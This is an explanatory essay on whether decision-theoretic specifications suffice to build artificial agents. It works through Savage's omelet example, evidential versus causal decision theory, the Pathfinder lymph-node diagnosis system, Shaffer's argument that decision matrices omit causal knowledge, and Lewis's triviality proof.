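# Building artificial agents from decision theory, and what incomplete specifications mean for their design

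## What it means to specify an agent with decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Economists, statisticians and philosophers worked out its standard form in the twentieth century, and computer scientists adopted it to design artificial agents, which are programs or robots that observe their surroundings and act on them. The theory's central rule, as given in Russell and Song's Berkeley lecture slides *Rational Decisions*, is that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, as judged by the agent or the person it serves. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

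Whether a programmer could make a rational machine by writing down a decision problem and adding the rule "maximise expected utility" depends on how much the description of the problem has to include. Even a problem about breakfast requires more detail than one might expect.

### The sixth egg

In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) described a cook making an omelet who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook has three options: break the sixth egg into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unseen. In *Savage's Omelet*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1977) remarked that this is the only example in "the book that made Bayesian decision theory respectable".

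The acts are the three things the cook can do, and the states are the ways the world might be. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, but by "world" he means only whatever the person is concerned with. Here that is one egg, so two states are enough. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person. A decision matrix has acts as rows, states as columns and outcomes in the cells. The numbers in brackets below are utilities that the philosopher Michael Shaffer assigned to Savage's outcomes in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* (2008).

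| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (6) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (1) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (4) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (3) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (2) | five-egg omelet (5) |

The last ingredient is the cook's credence in each state, that is, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an act a is then

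E(a) = Σ P(s) · u(outcome of a in s),

where the sum runs over the states s. If the cook's credence that the egg is good is p, the bowl scores 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p. The saucer scores 3 + p and throwing the egg away scores 5 − 3p. At even odds all three come to 3.5, and the rule permits any of them. At p = 0.9 the scores are 5.5, 3.9 and 2.3, so the egg should go into the bowl. Below one half it should go in the bin.

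With these utilities, using the saucer is never the single best act, which is odd, because most cooks would inspect a doubtful egg. This happens because Shaffer deducts two points for washing the saucer. If the deduction were half a point, the saucer's utilities would be 5.5 and 4.5, which average 5 at even odds, well above either alternative. The rational act therefore depends on how much the cook minds washing up, and somebody has to find that out before the machine can calculate expected utilities.

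Savage saw no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same outcome in every state. He therefore identified an act with a function that assigns one outcome to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for example, is the function that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. This keeps the formula simple because all the uncertainty is about which state is the actual one, but it also treats the outcome in every cell of the matrix as known. The matrix has no place for a cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils the bowl, let alone for one who lives, as Shaffer imagines, under causal laws that make rotten eggs improve an omelet. Savage anticipated the first kind of doubt and proposed treating it as uncertainty about the state.

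His best-known result is a representation theorem: if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, then there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The axioms require, for instance, that she can rank any two acts and that her rankings never run in a circle. The theorem describes a pattern in choices, not the mechanism that produces them. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational people act as if they maximised expected utility but need not do so explicitly. An engineer has to work in the other direction, because the machine has no preferences until they are generated from probabilities and utilities. Some theorists doubt that decision theory was meant to be used this way.

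### Good news and good effects

The formula above uses the same P(s) for every act. This is harmless in the omelet example, since nothing the cook does now can make the egg fresher, but it can give the wrong result when an act affects the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to use "pass" and "fail" as states when studying affects which of them comes about.

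Savage's theory avoids the mistake by requiring states that are independent of the acts. Savage wanted to infer a person's beliefs from her preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* objects that the modeller must already know which states she considers independent of her acts in order to set up the table. A programmer is in the same position. Jeffrey's theory drops the requirement and replaces P(s) with P(s | a), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. The student's credence in passing is higher given that he studies, and if the difference is large enough to outweigh the effort, the sum is higher for studying.

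Jeffrey's rule is the standard form of evidential decision theory, which weights outcomes by their probability given that the act is done. An act can be evidence for an outcome without causing it, as an example in Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* shows. A man at a bar would like a third appletini, but he strongly wants to avoid becoming a smoker. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order a third drink and more likely to take up smoking, but the drink does not cause the smoking. Titelbaum assigns utilities of 1 to having the drink and never smoking, 0 to refusing it and never smoking, −99 to having it and becoming a smoker, and −100 to refusing it and becoming a smoker.

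Suppose the man's credence that he will become a smoker is 0.3 given that he orders and 0.1 given that he does not. Ordering scores 0.3 × (−99) + 0.7 × 1 = −29. Refusing scores 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10. The evidential rule therefore favours refusing. Titelbaum thinks this is plainly wrong, because refusing a drink will not change the man's personality, which is already settled.

Causal decision theory weights outcomes by the probability that the act would bring them about. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(s | a) is the probability of s after observing a, while P(s | do(a)) is the probability of s after an intervention that sets a from outside. Someone who watches a stranger order a third drink has some reason to expect him to smoke one day. But if a bar gave every customer a third drink, that would not make anyone a smoker. So in the causal calculation, the man's probability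 of becoming a smoker is q whether or not he orders the drink. Ordering scores 1 − 100q and refusing scores −100q, so causal decision theory recommends ordering.

Philosophers still disagree about which rule is right, mostly over stranger cases in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. The rules also differ in what a programmer must supply. In the appletini case, records of who drinks and who smokes would give the evidential rule its probabilities, but the causal rule also requires knowing which correlations in those records reflect causal influence.

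### More than one decision

After breaking the egg into a saucer and looking at it, the cook still has to decide whether to tip it into the bowl or throw it away. The matrix is built on the assumption that the cook chooses sensibly. Savage deals with this by treating a whole plan as a single act. In a fuller table, "break into bowl" would become "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", with a separate row for taking the family to a restaurant instead. Taken to its limit, this approach means choosing today, in full detail, one plan for the rest of one's life. Savage calls that ridiculous and adds that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. His theory is for small worlds, which are modest problems isolated from the large one, and he says he cannot formulate criteria for isolating them.

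Engineers usually split the plan into steps instead, as a Markov decision process. Powell, in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, gives the classical description, which he does not himself find a useful model: a set of states, a set of acts, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ under act a, and a reward R(s, a) for taking act a in state s. With Shaffer's utilities as rewards, the saucer plan takes three lines:

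- Egg in its shell, break it into the saucer: a good egg in the saucer with probability p, a rotten one with probability 1 − p; reward 0.
- Good egg in the saucer, tip it into the bowl: breakfast; reward 4.
- Rotten egg in the saucer, throw it away: breakfast; reward 3.

A complete version would have a line for every act in every state, including the act of tipping a rotten egg into the bowl. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every situation the agent can be in, and the policy in these three lines is worth 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, just as in the matrix. To find the best policy in a problem that ends after some number of steps, a program works backwards from the end and gives each state the value

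V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

which is the reward now plus the expected value of wherever the act leads.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and act. A state must therefore contain everything about the past that still matters. This is another form of Savage's demand for a complete description. Often the agent cannot see the state, just as the cook cannot see through the shell. The three lines avoid this problem by treating breaking the egg as a random draw. In general, a process whose state the agent cannot see is partially observable, and the programmer must also specify how likely each observation is in each state.

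### What the programmer has to supply

How much of an agent a person must specify depends on the method used to build it. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Kochenderfer, 2015) compares these methods by what the designer must do. With explicit programming, the designer must foresee every situation and write the response to it. With planning, the designer supplies a model of the problem and an objective, and the computer searches for the actions to take.

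Kochenderfer's example of an agent is the collision-avoidance system on airliners. It observes the range, bearing and altitude of the other aircraft, and its acts are commands telling pilots to climb or descend. The effects of these commands are uncertain because pilots vary a good deal in how they respond. The system must prevent collisions without disrupting normal traffic, so a specification has to assign some penalty to a disruptive alert. Kochenderfer notes that the system took decades of careful design, though it looks simple.

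A decision-theoretic specification, then, has six parts, and any of them can be deficient.

| Part | In the omelet | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | bowl, saucer, bin | nobody listed a useful option, such as making toast |
| States | good, rotten | nobody thought of a possibility, such as a hard-boiled egg |
| Outcome of each act in each state | a rotten egg ruins the bowl | the causal link is unknown or wrong |
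| Probabilities | the credence p | the evidence supports no single number |
| Utilities | 6, 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 | the numbers ignore something the eater cares about, such as an allergy |
| Choice rule | maximise expected utility | the evidential and causal versions disagree |

In a Markov decision process the transition probabilities do the work of the third row.

Philosophers are familiar with the gaps in the lower half of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to expected utility theory. Two concern utilities, because some goods can't easily be compared on one scale and some values may be infinite or unbounded. The third concerns imprecise probabilities. The fourth, risk aversion, challenges the rule itself, because a person may reasonably care about more than the average.

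The top of the table has had less attention, though everything below depends on it. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) ask where Savage's states and outcomes come from. They start from descriptions of actions in a simple language and construct the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities while proving a representation theorem. The designer then doesn't have to specify states and outcomes directly, but still has to choose a language that can describe whatever turns out to matter.

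A missing state is especially awkward because the calculation doesn't reveal that it is missing. Suppose the sixth egg is hard-boiled. A machine that gave this a credence of one in a thousand could raise that credence when the egg felt wrong in the hand, but a machine with only "good" and "rotten" in its table has no such credence to raise. The second machine is unaware of the possibility, which differs from thinking it unlikely. Its credences in the two listed states still add up to one, the formula still returns a best act, and the result looks just like the output of a complete specification. Savage saw part of the danger. He wrote that making a small world means neglecting distinctions between states, and he distinguished this from ignoring some states outright. He allowed that ignoring states might be useful when the person regards them as virtually impossible, but a person can make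 that judgement only about states they have already thought of.

Researchers disagree about how much such gaps matter for building agents. Much artificial intelligence research assumes that a decision-theoretic specification is enough and that only modelling and computation remain. Shaffer argues that the matrix omits what an agent must know about causes, and that no one knows a coherent way to add it. Causal decision theorists, and researchers who work with explicit causal models, hold that the missing knowledge can be written into the theory. Others would build agents on simpler rules, or on rules suited to limited time, memory and information, because no real machine can carry out the full calculation. Those who study embedded agents, which are physical parts of the world they reason about, consider the theory unfinished because its tables describe an agent outside that world.

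## The case that a decision-theoretic specification is enough to build an agent

Engineers who think a decision-theoretic specification is enough to build an agent hold that the theory settles what an agent should do with whatever knowledge it has, so the remaining work is to collect the knowledge and compute with it. They do not think that writing such a specification is easy. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that one could see maximising expected utility as a definition of the whole problem of AI, but that defining the problem does not solve it.

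The theory is attractive because one standard covers belief, action and the gathering of information. The agent uses Bayes' theorem to revise its credences when evidence comes in, and the expected-utility rule to choose how to act on them. It can use the same rule to work out the value of information. If Savage's cook could learn for free whether the sixth egg was good, she would break a good egg into the bowl (utility 6) and throw a rotten one away (5). At even odds, her expected utility would be 5.5 instead of 3.5, so the information would be worth 2. If her credence that the egg is good were 0.9, the value would fall to 0.4, because the information would probably not change her choice. The information is never worth more than 2, which is the amount Shaffer deducts for washing the saucer.

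*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) defends this standard by repeating some well-known arguments that an agent who departs from it can be exploited. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A. It then has A again and less money. An agent whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. These arguments support only consistency, and a consistent agent could still have badly wrong beliefs.

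The engineers also accept that specifications are incomplete. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, say that every model of a real situation is incomplete, and that the skill lies in knowing what to leave out. They judge a proposed addition by whether it would be likely to change the recommended decision. This test works well for additions that somebody has proposed, but it doesn't help with possibilities that nobody thought of.

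### The hungry monkey

*Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (Feldman and Sproull, 1977) is an early attempt to combine decision theory with AI planning. It uses a standard exercise for planning programs, in which a hungry monkey must push a box under some hanging bananas and climb on it to reach them. A planning program of the time worked from a list of facts, such as where the box is, and a list of operators, each with its preconditions and the facts it would add or delete. Climbing, for example, requires the monkey to be at the box, and it changes the monkey's height. From these lists the program would find the sequence walk, push, climb, eat.

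If the room contains four boxes there are four such plans, and a purely symbolic program has no grounds for choosing among them. Feldman and Sproull gave eating a utility of 200 and gave every step a cost. With the best-placed box, walking costs 13, pushing 36, climbing 20 and eating 5, which leaves 126. They then supposed that some boxes were cardboard and would collapse. If the chance that a box is wooden is 0.8, the plan is worth

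0.8 × 126 + 0.2 × (−69) = 87,

where −69 is the cost of walking, pushing and climbing for nothing.

The same arithmetic shows which changes to the plan are worth making. Adding a fallback, in which the monkey clears away the wreckage and tries another box, raises the plan's value from 87 to 96. The monkey can instead thump the box before pushing it, at a cost of 10, to find out what it is made of. One time in five, this saves the 56 points it would lose by pushing and climbing a useless box. The information is therefore worth 11.2, and the plan's value rises to about 88 after subtracting the cost of the thump. Inspecting the box from across the room costs 20 and gives a wrong answer one time in ten, and a plan that relies on this is worth 69. The best strategy Feldman and Sproull found uses both tests and fallbacks and is worth 105.

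They report no running program for the monkey, though Feldman had already helped build a decision-theoretic program for dividing images into regions. Their design shows that utilities let a planner trade cost against reliability, which the planners of the day could not do. But the design still needed operators to describe what each act does and a symbolic planner to produce the options. The planner could not produce a plan to fly to the box, because nobody had written an operator for flying.

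### The missing numbers

The best-known early objection came from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who argued in 1969 that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities is not ordinarily available. Feldman and Sproull conceded much of this, writing that applying Bayes' theorem to a series of tests could require a huge number of conditional probabilities, and that people find such numbers hard to give.

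A little counting shows the size of the problem. Suppose a doctor is considering 60 diseases and 130 findings, each of which is simply present or absent. To allow for every way in which the findings might go together, a specification needs a probability for each combination under each disease. There are 2¹³⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁹. If the findings are independent of one another once the disease is known, then

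P(f₁, …, fₙ | d) = P(f₁ | d) × … × P(fₙ | d),

and 60 × 130 = 7,800 numbers are enough.

Medical programs of the 1960s and early 1970s relied on this assumption. According to Heckerman and colleagues, most performed well and several diagnosed more accurately than experienced physicians. But the programs covered small domains, and the assumption is often false. In some lymph node diseases, for instance, a tissue section with many follicles (round clusters of immune cells) is much more likely to have damaged sinuses between them. A program that treats the two findings as independent counts some of the evidence twice. One group of researchers found that their program became less accurate as they added findings, and traced the decline to this mistake.

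Many AI researchers therefore turned to other ways of handling uncertainty. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating infections, attached a "certainty factor" to each of its rules. A rule might raise the belief in appendicitis by 0.7 given peritonitis, regardless of why the doctor suspected peritonitis. Heckerman and colleagues show how this can fail. Vaginal bleeding suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which can cause peritonitis. The bleeding should therefore make peritonitis more likely and appendicitis less likely, but the rule makes appendicitis more likely too. They add that certainty factors still rely on the independence assumption, and on an even stronger version of it when there are more than two possible diseases.

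Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988), in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a revival of interest in decision theory. The case for returning to it had two parts. One was that a probability can be an expert's degree of belief, so a builder who lacks statistics can ask somebody. The other was that most of the 10³⁹ numbers are unnecessary, because an expert can usually say which things bear directly on which. A belief network records such judgements as a diagram, with a node for each variable and arrows for dependence. A missing arrow is a claim of independence, and the probability of any complete description is

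P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

where the parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it. The builder therefore has to ask only how each variable depends on its parents. An arrow stands for probabilistic dependence and need not stand for causation.

An influence diagram adds decision and utility nodes to the network, making it a nearly complete decision-theoretic specification. For the omelet, the diagram has a node for the state of the egg, a node for the cook's choice, and arrows from both to a utility node. If she can smell the egg first, the builder adds a node for the smell, with an arrow from the egg to the smell and another from the smell to the choice. The arrow into the choice means the cook knows the smell when she decides. *Decision Analytic Networks in Artificial Intelligence* describes these diagrams as common ground between AI researchers and decision analysts,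 whose methods had long diverged.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, was a practical test of this answer. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Lawrence Fagan at Stanford began the project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. Even doctors find these diseases difficult to diagnose. In a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, specialists changed up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

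The program covers more than 60 diseases and 130 features, most of them visible under a microscope. A pathologist enters what she sees, and the program computes the probability of each disease, then suggests what to look for next. In one example, she reports that follicles fill more than 90% of the section, lie back to back and show polarity. The program suggests looking for monocytoid cells. She finds that they are prominent, and the early phase of AIDS is the only disease left on the list.

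To choose the next feature, the program applies the reasoning of the cook and the free advice. Write φ for the findings so far, φ′ for the findings with one more added, and dx(φ) for the diagnosis with the highest expected utility given φ. The value of examining feature f is

VI(f) = Σ P(φ′ | φ) · [EU(dx(φ′) | φ′) − EU(dx(φ) | φ′)],

where the sum runs over the possible results. A result that would leave the diagnosis unchanged adds nothing. The program subtracts the cost of the observation, and if no feature is worth its cost it advises the pathologist to stop.

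Pathfinder simplifies the calculation by assuming that the pathologist will make her diagnosis after one more observation. A full calculation would compare whole strategies, such as "examine f₃, and if it is present examine f₂", and with n features left there are more than 2ⁿ of those. The shortcut can miss two features that are informative together but not worth examining singly. An earlier program for heart disease lost little accuracy by taking the same shortcut. For Pathfinder, Heckerman and colleagues relied only on Nathwani's judgment that the questions were nearly always good.

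### Whose utilities?

The calculation needs a utility u(d, d′) for having disease d and receiving the diagnosis d′. The builders thought these numbers should be the patient's, but they got them from Nathwani, who knew the consequences of each misdiagnosis. They asked him to imagine that he was ill and to ignore professional concerns such as embarrassment and lawsuits.

For a grave outcome, such as having Hodgkin's disease when the doctor has diagnosed mononucleosis, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and named the risk of death at which he would be indifferent to taking it. For minor outcomes, he named the amount he would pay to avoid them. He valued small risks of death at $20 per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of dying), so $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics equaled 5 micromorts. Sixty diseases make about 3,600 pairs of actual and diagnosed disease.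 Grouping diseases with the same treatment and prognosis reduced these to 1,296, and breaking the utilities into parts, such as the harm of delayed treatment, removed more than 80% of the rest. The assessment still took about 60 hours.

Pathfinder's builders did not let it recommend a diagnosis because they had noticed that its choice could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's. Suppose the probability of mononucleosis is 0.9 and that of Hodgkin's disease is 0.1. Treating at once means a 0.9 chance of needless chemotherapy and radiotherapy, while waiting means a 0.1 chance of a dangerous delay. Immediate treatment is better only if the patient thinks the delay is more than nine times as bad as the needless treatment. Patients could reasonably disagree about how the two compare, since the treatment is likely to cause sterility.

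The advice about what to examine next was less sensitive to the utilities. In an informal study, the builders replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude scheme that gave 1 to any diagnosis that was right about whether the disease was malignant and 0 to any other. The program's suggestions were often similar, so the builders kept that feature. They could not specify the utilities for every patient, so they checked which outputs depended on them and withheld those.

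### How well it worked

The team tried several alternatives before settling on decision theory. A version built on logical rules frustrated Nathwani with irrelevant questions. The team then considered fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague terms, but found that experts disagreed about what the terms meant. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells "rare" if a section of four square centimetres contained one to five of them, while another allowed up to ten. Four experts then agreed on exact definitions, so the team no longer needed to reason with vague terms. The next version was based on the Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns degrees of support to hypotheses without treating them as probabilities. Nathwani was satisfied with it, but his colleagues then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling him. According to Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988),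 he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman then formally compared three methods, all using the same probabilities from Nathwani. A pathology resident entered the features of 26 cases, and Nathwani rated each method's results from 0 to 10, seeing them in random order. Bayes' theorem with the independence assumption averaged 8.52, a method related to certainty factors 7.33, and the Dempster–Shafer version 0.03. Judged by Nathwani's utilities, using the Dempster–Shafer version instead of Bayes' theorem was like accepting an extra 1% risk of death.

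That is a good result for probability, with some qualifications. Heckerman describes the Dempster–Shafer version as the work of novices, so its score is weak evidence against the theory. He also dropped two of the 26 cases. Nathwani had found their lists of observations confusing, and both Bayes' theorem and the certainty-factor method had given every disease a probability of zero. The utilities also hardly mattered to the final diagnosis. Maximising expected utility instead of picking the most likely disease saved an average of 20 micromorts per case, which was not statistically significant. In 20 of the 24 remaining cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis, so the utilities could make little difference.

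The team next had to drop the independence assumption. They could not draw a belief network for the whole field directly, so Heckerman devised the similarity network. The expert draws small networks for telling a few diseases apart, and a program joins them into a large one. A second tool, the partition, let the program derive most of the probabilities from others. Heckerman and Nathwani, in *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II*, credit these two tools with making Pathfinder practical to build.

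Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani.

| | Independence assumed | Dependencies included |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to define features and diseases | 8 | 8 |
| Hours to build the network | none | 35 |
| Hours to assess probabilities | 40 | 39 |
| Probabilities the program needs | 16,620 | 74,854 |
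| Probabilities Nathwani supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Nathwani's average rating, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Best diagnosis matches Nathwani's, out of 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

So an expert could supply the missing numbers. Nathwani gave 13,736 probabilities in 39 hours, about one every ten seconds. Few can have been precise at that speed, yet the program that used them usually agreed with him.

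The network also helped Nathwani give better numbers. The newer version clearly outscored the older one in 12 cases, and the dependencies contributed to eight of these. The pathologist had observed features that depended on each other in only three of the eight. In the other five, the gain came from asking Nathwani narrower questions. For example, the builders asked which kinds of large cell a disease produces and then what colour each kind is, instead of how often the disease produces large cells of a certain colour, so he no longer had to average over the kinds in his head.

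The test compared Pathfinder's diagnoses with Nathwani's own judgement, made from the same list of features that the program received, so the program could at best equal him. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that Pathfinder was at least as accurate as its expert, but the test measured how well it reproduced his beliefs. They did not use the patient's true disease as the standard because non-specialists made so many mistakes in recognising features under the microscope that these completely hid the difference between the two versions. The program depended on a human to identify the features, and errors in that step could outweigh everything the builders had gained by refining the probabilities.

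Running real cases also exposed gaps in the specification. Nathwani had said that clusters of a certain cell never occur in most of the diseases, but then saw small numbers of them where he had expected none. He watched for them in his daily work for a year and revised his figures. A false zero is a particularly bad mistake because Bayes' theorem multiplies by it, so no later evidence can raise the disease's probability above zero. Stanford University's *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance* attributes misdiagnoses in 10% of cases to incorrect zeros.

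The older version also missed a distinction between states. It treated necrotizing lymphadenitis as one disease, but the disease has two subtypes. One always involves dead tissue. The other may not, but it never shows large numbers of plasma cells. A sample with no dead tissue and many plasma cells therefore rules out both. The program still wrongly listed the disease as a possibility because it had mixed the two subtypes' probabilities together. Savage had warned about neglecting such distinctions.

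### Why lymph nodes suited the method

The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version of Pathfinder in 1988. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, and the team had built similar systems for other tissues, including breast, bone and skin. The approach evidently extended beyond lymph nodes, but these problems share features that made them easier to specify than most.

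The states were unusually clear. Two lymph-node diseases almost never occur in the same part of the same node, so Pathfinder's builders could treat them as mutually exclusive, and with more than 60 diseases on the list, they could reasonably assume it was complete. Nothing a pathologist does at the microscope changes which disease the patient has, so the same probabilities apply to every act, and the evidential and causal rules agree. Doctors could also judge the probabilities the builders needed. How often a disease produces a finding is fairly stable, whereas how likely the disease is given the finding depends on how common the other causes are. The builders could ask doctors for the first figure and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the second.

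The outcomes were simple only because Nathwani had already judged their consequences. When he assigned a number to mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis, he drew on what he knew about how the disease progresses and how treatment affects it. The program has no model of either. Shaffer attributes such successes to causal knowledge that people put in by hand.

Finally, the possible acts, naming one of the listed diseases or examining another feature, were few and known in advance. Henrion and colleagues call tasks like this analytic, and consider them the area of AI where decision theory has had the most obvious influence. They contrast analytic tasks with synthetic ones, such as planning and design, where the main difficulty is constructing even one workable option. The monkey's problem was synthetic, and Feldman and Sproull needed a symbolic planner to produce the plans before they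 could rank them by utility.

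## The case that a decision matrix leaves out what the agent must know about causes

Someone had to specify in the monkey's planner that pushing a box moves it, and Pathfinder's utilities depended on Nathwani's knowledge of how an untreated lymphoma progresses. Shaffer argues that decision theorists have never properly accounted for such causal knowledge. If he is right, the theory itself is flawed, and programmers could not fix it by collecting more facts.

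### What a guide has to take for granted

Shaffer begins from the view that decision theory is meant to guide agents who have a decision to make and to give engineers a framework for building artificial agents, and he asks what other purpose it could have. Some theorists have answers, but an engineer who plans to compute a machine's choices from a matrix is using the theory as a guide, whatever its inventors intended.

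People are obliged to follow a guide only if they are able to. Shaffer says an agent has no obligation to act on a rule if she cannot supply the information it calls for. For example, "Bet on the winning horse" is excellent advice, but bettors have no obligation to follow it because they cannot know in advance which horse will win.

To apply the expected-utility rule, the cook needs an outcome in every cell of her matrix. Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes, which assumes that she already has these outcomes. Shaffer calls the definition metaphysically dubious because a person who knew no causal laws could not tell which function a given act was. For all she knew, cracking the egg might ruin the other eggs, turn them to gold or make them fly away.

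Nobody has this knowledge in general. A cook can be wrong about one causal link, such as the effect of a rotten egg, or about laws that matter in many decisions. So the matrix is an incomplete description of her problem, and Shaffer concludes that she has no duty to maximise expected utility based on it.

The question for the man at the bar was whether his act would influence the state. The cook knows that her act will not affect whether the egg is rotten, but she still has to know what breaking it into the bowl would do.

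In some places Shaffer requires the agent to know which laws hold in her world, and in others he allows that degrees of belief about them might be enough. The strong requirement is hard to defend, because a cook with good grounds for thinking that rotten eggs ruin omelets is unlucky rather than irrational if she happens to live somewhere they don't. It is more reasonable to require only that a complete specification include the cook's credences about what her acts would cause, alongside her credences about the egg.

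### The omelet under other laws

To show that knowledge of causes affects the choice, Shaffer imagines a world with different causal laws, where a rotten egg added to five good ones makes a good six-egg omelet, and six good eggs in one bowl ruin each other.

His printed figures for this world contain slips. He gives breaking the egg into the bowl an expected utility of 3.5, but his own utilities give 4, the same as for throwing the egg away. He also values a five-egg omelet with a good egg wasted at 2 under the ordinary laws and at 3 under the odd ones. The table below uses reworked figures that give each outcome the same utility under both sets of laws.

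| Act | Ordinary laws, good egg | Ordinary laws, rotten egg | Odd laws, good egg | Odd laws, rotten egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | six-egg omelet (6) | no omelet (0) | no omelet (0) | six-egg omelet (6) |
| Saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (5) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (3.5) | no omelet, saucer to wash (−0.5) | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (5) |
| Bin | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (3) | five-egg omelet (4) | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (3) | five-egg omelet (4) |

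At even odds, the bowl scores 3 and the bin 3.5 under either set of laws. The saucer scores 4.25 under the ordinary laws and 2.25 under the odd ones. The cook should therefore use the saucer in the ordinary world and the bin in the odd one, even though her options, her credences about the egg and her tastes are the same in both.

Under the odd laws, Shaffer has the cook tip the egg from the saucer into the bowl whatever it looks like. But a cook who knew those laws would tip in a rotten egg and throw a good one away. If washing the saucer takes half a point off the wasted-egg outcome, she would get 2.5 with a good egg and 5 with a rotten one, an average of 3.75, and the saucer would beat the bin after all. She would then choose the saucer under either set of laws, but the laws would still matter to her next decision, because she would do opposite things with the egg she found.

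Shaffer also mentions a more ordinary doubt than magical eggs, namely whether a rotten egg in the bowl might simply leave a five-egg omelet. With the utilities above, that would raise the score for using the bowl from 3 to 5 and make it the best act. A kitchen robot with no experience of eggs could easily be unsure about this.

### Adding the missing probabilities

What the cook lacks is a probability for statements such as "if I broke the egg into the bowl and it was rotten, there would be no omelet". Shaffer calls these deliberative counterfactuals, and he holds that a complete matrix needs a probability for one in every combination of act, state and outcome. Writing A > C for "if A were so, C would be so", he revises the formula for expected utility, for a given set of laws L, to

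E(a) = Σ P(s) · P(L) · u(o) · P((a & s & L) > o).

This version is simplified because a cook who is unsure of the laws must also add up the results for each set she considers possible. Suppose she gives the ordinary laws a credence of r and the odd ones 1 − r, and uses the saucer row as it stands in the table. The saucer then scores 4.25r + 2.25(1 − r), which beats the bin only if r is greater than 5/8.

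The last factor in the formula made no difference to that sum because each set of laws gave one outcome for each cell, so every counterfactual had a probability of 1 or 0. This factor matters when the laws and the listed states do not determine the outcome, as when the cook cracks an egg and the yolk may or may not break. Savage and Jeffrey would remove such cases by dividing the states more finely, and causal modellers would assign a probability to the causal link. But Shaffer thinks no known proposal gives the last factor a coherent meaning.

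The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probability that C would happen if A did can't equal the conditional probability, P(C | A), in every belief state a person might be in. P(C | A) is the most natural candidate. Using it would equate the probability that the yolk would break if she cracked the egg with the probability that it breaks given that she cracks it, which a builder can estimate by counting.

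### Lewis's proof

Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, reviews the proof and then strengthens it. To see how the proof works, suppose someone has rolled a fair die out of sight. Let A be "it landed even" and C be "it landed six". The probability of C is 1/6, and the probability of C given A is 1/3. The proposal requires a person's credence in "if it landed even, it landed six" to equal her probability of C given A, both now and after anything she might learn.

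By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(A > C) = P(A > C | C) · P(C) + P(A > C | ¬C) · P(¬C).

If she learns that the die landed six, her probability of six given even becomes 1, so by the proposal her credence in the conditional is also 1. If she learns that it did not land six, both are 0. Putting these numbers in gives

P(A > C) = 1 · 1/6 + 0 · 5/6 = 1/6.

But the proposal also requires P(A > C) to be 1/3 before she learns anything. Both requirements can hold only if P(C | A) = P(C), that is, if landing even doesn't change the probability of landing six. A person could satisfy the proposal only if her beliefs were so simple that hardly anything was evidence for anything else, which is why philosophers call this a triviality result.

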